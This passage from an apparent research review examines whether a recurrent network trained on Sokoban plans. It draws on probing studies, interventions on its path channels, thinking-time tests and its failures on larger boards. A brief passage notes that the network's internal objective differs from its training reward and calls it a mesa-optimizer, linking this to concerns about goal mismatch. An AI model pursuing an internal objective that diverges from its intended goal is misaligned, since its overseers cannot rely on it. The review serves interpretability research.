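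The best reply is to define each substitution by the information it supplies. A list of objects, colours and positions describes the present scene, while the number of steps to the gem depends on the goal and on what later actions will do. If a description of the scene restores an agent's performance, the agent could already work out the consequences it needed. If only information about the goal and later actions restores it, the agent could not work them out, whichever part of the network should have computed them.

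It also matters when the agent computes the labels. If it learned them in training, they will be wrong when familiar steps lead somewhere new, as happens with the successor representation. If it instead computes them for each level by following the keys from box to box, and then uses them to choose, then by the definition used here it is searching, even if the computation happens in layers an engineer would call perception.

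The form of the information matters as well as its content. In Hill and colleagues' experiment, agents did better with a view that showed less of the grid. An agent that fails with a complete list of objects might succeed if the list gave each position relative to the agent. Researchers would need to try both kinds of list before attributing the failure to search.

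## Does a network known to plan pass such tests?

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares in a walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. Any box can go on any target, but placing one too early may block another. The player isn't given a workable order, so Sokoban is an unstated-order test with one subgoal per box. It is also a rare case where researchers have examined the inside of a successful network and found a planning process, so they can check what causes the network's successes and failures on new levels.

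### A network that uses extra time

Guez and colleagues, whose networks also learned Box-World, trained their Sokoban agent by reinforcement learning alone, without a simulator of the game or a search algorithm. The network keeps a set of numbers for every square of the board and repeatedly updates each set from the neighbouring squares. It runs through its three layers three times before each move and carries the results over to the next.

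The network trained on 900,000 generated levels with four boxes each and then solved 99% of new levels from the same generator. An earlier agent with a built-in component for simulating future moves solved 84%.

Guez and colleagues also tested whether the network could use extra time. For up to ten steps at the start of a level, they replaced its chosen moves with ones that did nothing, so it kept processing the same picture. Success on levels of medium difficulty rose by about 5%, while a simpler recurrent network didn't improve.

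Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own copy and found almost the same gain, 4.7%, from six extra steps. With those steps, the network solved an additional 6.9% of all levels but failed 2.2% that it had solved without them.

Many of the gains came from avoiding a hasty first push. On levels that the network solved only with the pause, it put its first box on a target about four steps too early when it had no pause. In one example, it started by moving box C and then blocked box B while pushing box A into place. After six thinking steps, it moved A first, then B, then C. Its skills were the same both times, and only the order it chose changed. *Pacing Outside the Box*, a post about this work, calls the network greedy by default.

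The network also creates its own pauses. Early in a level, it sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues call this pacing. Forcing the network to take six thinking steps removed about 75% of these early circles. When the researchers replaced a circle with a pause of the same length, the agent followed the same path as it had after circling for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. They also trained versions that were penalized less for standing still than for moving, and these versions stood still instead of making many of their circles.

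Garriga-Alonso (2023) stressed in the talk *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks* that the network had never trained with forced pauses. But it had apparently learned to create similar pauses by pacing, so the pauses in the original result were less new to it than they seemed.

### Reading the plan

Bush and colleagues trained probes on a copy of the network to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. The predictions formed connected paths from boxes to targets, often early in the level, and became more accurate when the network had extra time. The network sometimes revised its plan. In one level, it first planned to push a box down a short corridor, where the box would have cut the agent off from the rest of the puzzle. Within a few rounds of computation, the plan switched to a longer route.

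Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, which they presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, worked out much of how these plans arise. The network has 96 channels, each a grid of numbers that corresponds to the board. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high number on a square means that the agent will push a box right from there. The network builds a plan in four steps:

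1. It marks the first squares of possible paths beside the boxes and the targets.
2. It extends the paths, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. A "right" mark on one square produces another on the next square to the right, because a box pushed right would land there.
3. Walls produce negative numbers, which spread back along a path and weaken it until an alternative can take over.
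4. Where two directions compete on the same square, each suppresses the other and the stronger one wins.

The second step contains part of a transition model, since the weights encode where a push leaves a box. The strength of a path works somewhat like a value, because it determines which path survives. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues call it "sort of a value function" in their conference slides for *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*.

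Altering these parts changed the behaviour or the plan in the expected ways. Bush and colleagues ran the first two experiments in the table, and Taufeeque and colleagues ran the others.

| What the researchers altered | What happened |
|---|---|
| Marked the longer of two routes for the agent and erased the shorter | The agent took the longer route in 90–99% of attempts, depending on the layer, against 28–34% for random changes |
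| Did the same for a box's route | The box took the longer route in 56–81% of attempts, against 4–32% |
| Erased what the 59 channels that hold paths had stored from earlier steps | The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%, against 10.5% for the other 37 channels |
| Cut the connections through which "down" and "right" compete | Both paths stayed active |
| Made the negative numbers at a wall positive | The plan ran straight through the wall |
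| Started the network with two partly drawn paths, each two squares from the target | It chose a path of 13 squares over one of 7 |

The last result shows that the network's internal standard differs from its training reward, which penalised every step. The network usually favours short paths only because they connect first, not because path strength measures length. The difference is harmless here, but Hubinger and colleagues worried about this kind of mismatch.

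In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded with low confidence that the network did not search, partly because they could find no separate value for each plan. The later study found that path strength partly serves as such a value, and calls the network a mesa-optimizer. The network does search by the definition used here, since it extends rival paths, predicts where pushes lead and drops the paths that hit walls. But it compares pieces of paths more than complete solutions. Taufeeque and colleagues also couldn't interpret 21 of the 96 channels.

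### More boxes, moving walls and bigger boards

The network still performs well after some changes. Guez and colleagues trained it with four boxes and tested it with seven, and its success rate fell by 3.5%. If each box added an independent risk of failure, 99% success with four boxes would predict about 98% with seven. The actual loss was slightly larger, but seven boxes also make the board more crowded.

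Bush and colleagues showed examples where a wall appeared during the level and blocked the obvious route, or disappeared and opened a better one. The network changed its plan in both cases. This resembles the detour task that Tolman gave to rats, and an agent following a stored list of moves for the level would fail it. However, these were selected examples on handmade levels, and Bush and colleagues gave no success rate.

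The network had more trouble with larger boards. Its last part accepts only a 10 × 10 board, so Taufeeque and colleagues replaced that part with a tiny network that reads the next move from the recurrent layers. On puzzles designed by people, this version solved 221 of the 486 that fitted the original size, 38 of the 203 that were too long in one direction and 64 of the 484 that were too long in both. The largest had three to four times the area of a training level.

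We can learn little about planning from these scores alone. The replacement chose the same move as the original only 78% of the time on ordinary levels, so it may have disrupted some good plans. The puzzles also vary greatly in difficulty. The network solved 87% of a set made for children and none of the 50 puzzles in another set.

Zigzag levels give clearer evidence. The network has to push boxes through long lanes, which takes many moves but few choices. It solved these levels up to 15 × 15 and failed on every larger one, no matter how much computation time it had. Its behaviour alone might suggest that it could not search further ahead.

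The channels suggest a different explanation. On large boards, the marks that make up a path fade as the path gets longer. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that maintain the marks by 1.2, the network solved zigzag levels up to 25 × 25. Unlike an oracle substitution, this change gave the network no information about the level. The network already had a method for finding the route, but its plan faded before the two ends of the path met. One could also call this a failure of search, because the same numbers store the plan and carry the search forward. Strengthening the weights too much left the network stuck in a loop on a 40 × 40 level, unable to abandon a wrong path.

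### Failures in choosing the order

Some failures occur on boards of the usual size and seem to come from the search itself. In one training level, the agent pushes a box onto a target, pushes it off to make room for a second box, then swaps them back, and repeats this indefinitely. Taufeeque and colleagues compare this to Sussman's anomaly, a classic problem in which a planning program that handles one subgoal at a time undoes the first while achieving the second. They report that such cases are rare.

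The hasty pushes are more common. In these cases, the network can find a good order but starts acting before it finds one. But more thinking time doesn't always help. The network solved one level with up to 16 thinking steps and failed it with 32 or more.

The order of the boxes is also the part of the plan that researchers understand least. A probe could predict fairly well which box the agent would push next, but altering that prediction inside the network changed the agent's behaviour accordingly only 5.5% of the time. Altering the direction of a box in the same way worked 49% of the time. The 2025 study can't explain how the network decides when to leave one box and move to another. In the same study, moving the agent's starting position by one square sometimes changed the plan for no good reason.

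### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies held out particular orders or combinations of box moves. Guez and colleagues divided their levels at random and by difficulty. Four boxes allow only 24 orders, so if the orders were equally common, each would occur in about 37,500 of the 900,000 training levels. The network's success on new levels shows that it can handle new layouts, but it may have practised every kind of ordering problem in those levels during training.

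A recombination test would need a new network and a sorted training set. The boxes look identical, so researchers would have to define each order by the reason it is needed. In one type of level, the box closest to a target must wait because it would block a corridor. In another, the agent must first push a box away from the targets to clear a passage. The network would train on many levels of each type, then be tested on levels that require both. A solver program could check every level, and the researchers could match the training and test levels for board size, number of boxes and solution length.

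The network's success rates on the two separate types of level would give a baseline for the combined levels. If it fell short of that baseline, the path channels would help to explain why. If the right paths appeared and then faded, that would suggest a problem with how the network stores plans. If they remained strong but the agent pushed the boxes in the wrong order, the problem would more likely be in the search. Forced thinking steps would then show whether the network could find the right order with more time. The network already struggles with some dependencies between boxes, so it could well fail parts of this test even though it plans.

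### A planner for one game

The Sokoban network falls well short of general-purpose search, which would accept a wide range of goals. Moving a target to another square changes the network's plan, but the network cannot accept a goal such as "leave the left-hand box where it is".

The network's knowledge of the game is equally narrow. Its fixed weights encode the rule that a push moves a box one square. If boxes instead slid until they hit something, the network would presumably keep planning paths by the old rule, whereas a planner that could learn the new rule would soon adapt. Guez and colleagues describe what such networks learn as approximate planning tailored to the domain. The same design also learned Box-World, but it was trained separately for that game. Weights that extend a path across neighbouring squares do not help a network work out which key opens which distant lock.

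The Sokoban network would therefore do no better on the red-door level than an agent that had only stored routines. A researcher who saw only that failure might conclude that the network could not search. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but they say it is still an open question whether an ordinary agent can learn to plan in an arbitrary environment.

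### Thinking time as a test

The forced pause is an attractive test because it requires no access to the network's workings. A routine that maps each picture directly to a move gains nothing from seeing the same picture six times, whereas a search may get further. Bush and colleagues' network began to benefit from extra time at about the same point in training as readable plans emerged.

However, extra computation can help for reasons other than planning. Information in these networks travels mostly from square to square, so a pause might simply give information about a distant wall time to arrive. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes a network that solves mazes by repeatedly blocking off dead ends until only the route remains. This takes more rounds in a larger maze, but it doesn't involve proposing routes and choosing between them.

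The test can also miss a plan. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a network with no memory between steps, so a pause could not help it. Yet a probe could read the network's future box movements about as well as those of the recurrent network.

A more informative version would compare levels where a tempting first push makes the puzzle unsolvable with levels of similar size where the order doesn't matter. If a pause mainly let information from distant parts of the level arrive, it should help on both. If it gave the network time to find a workable order, most of the benefit should appear on the first kind, as it did when the network moved A, then B, then C.
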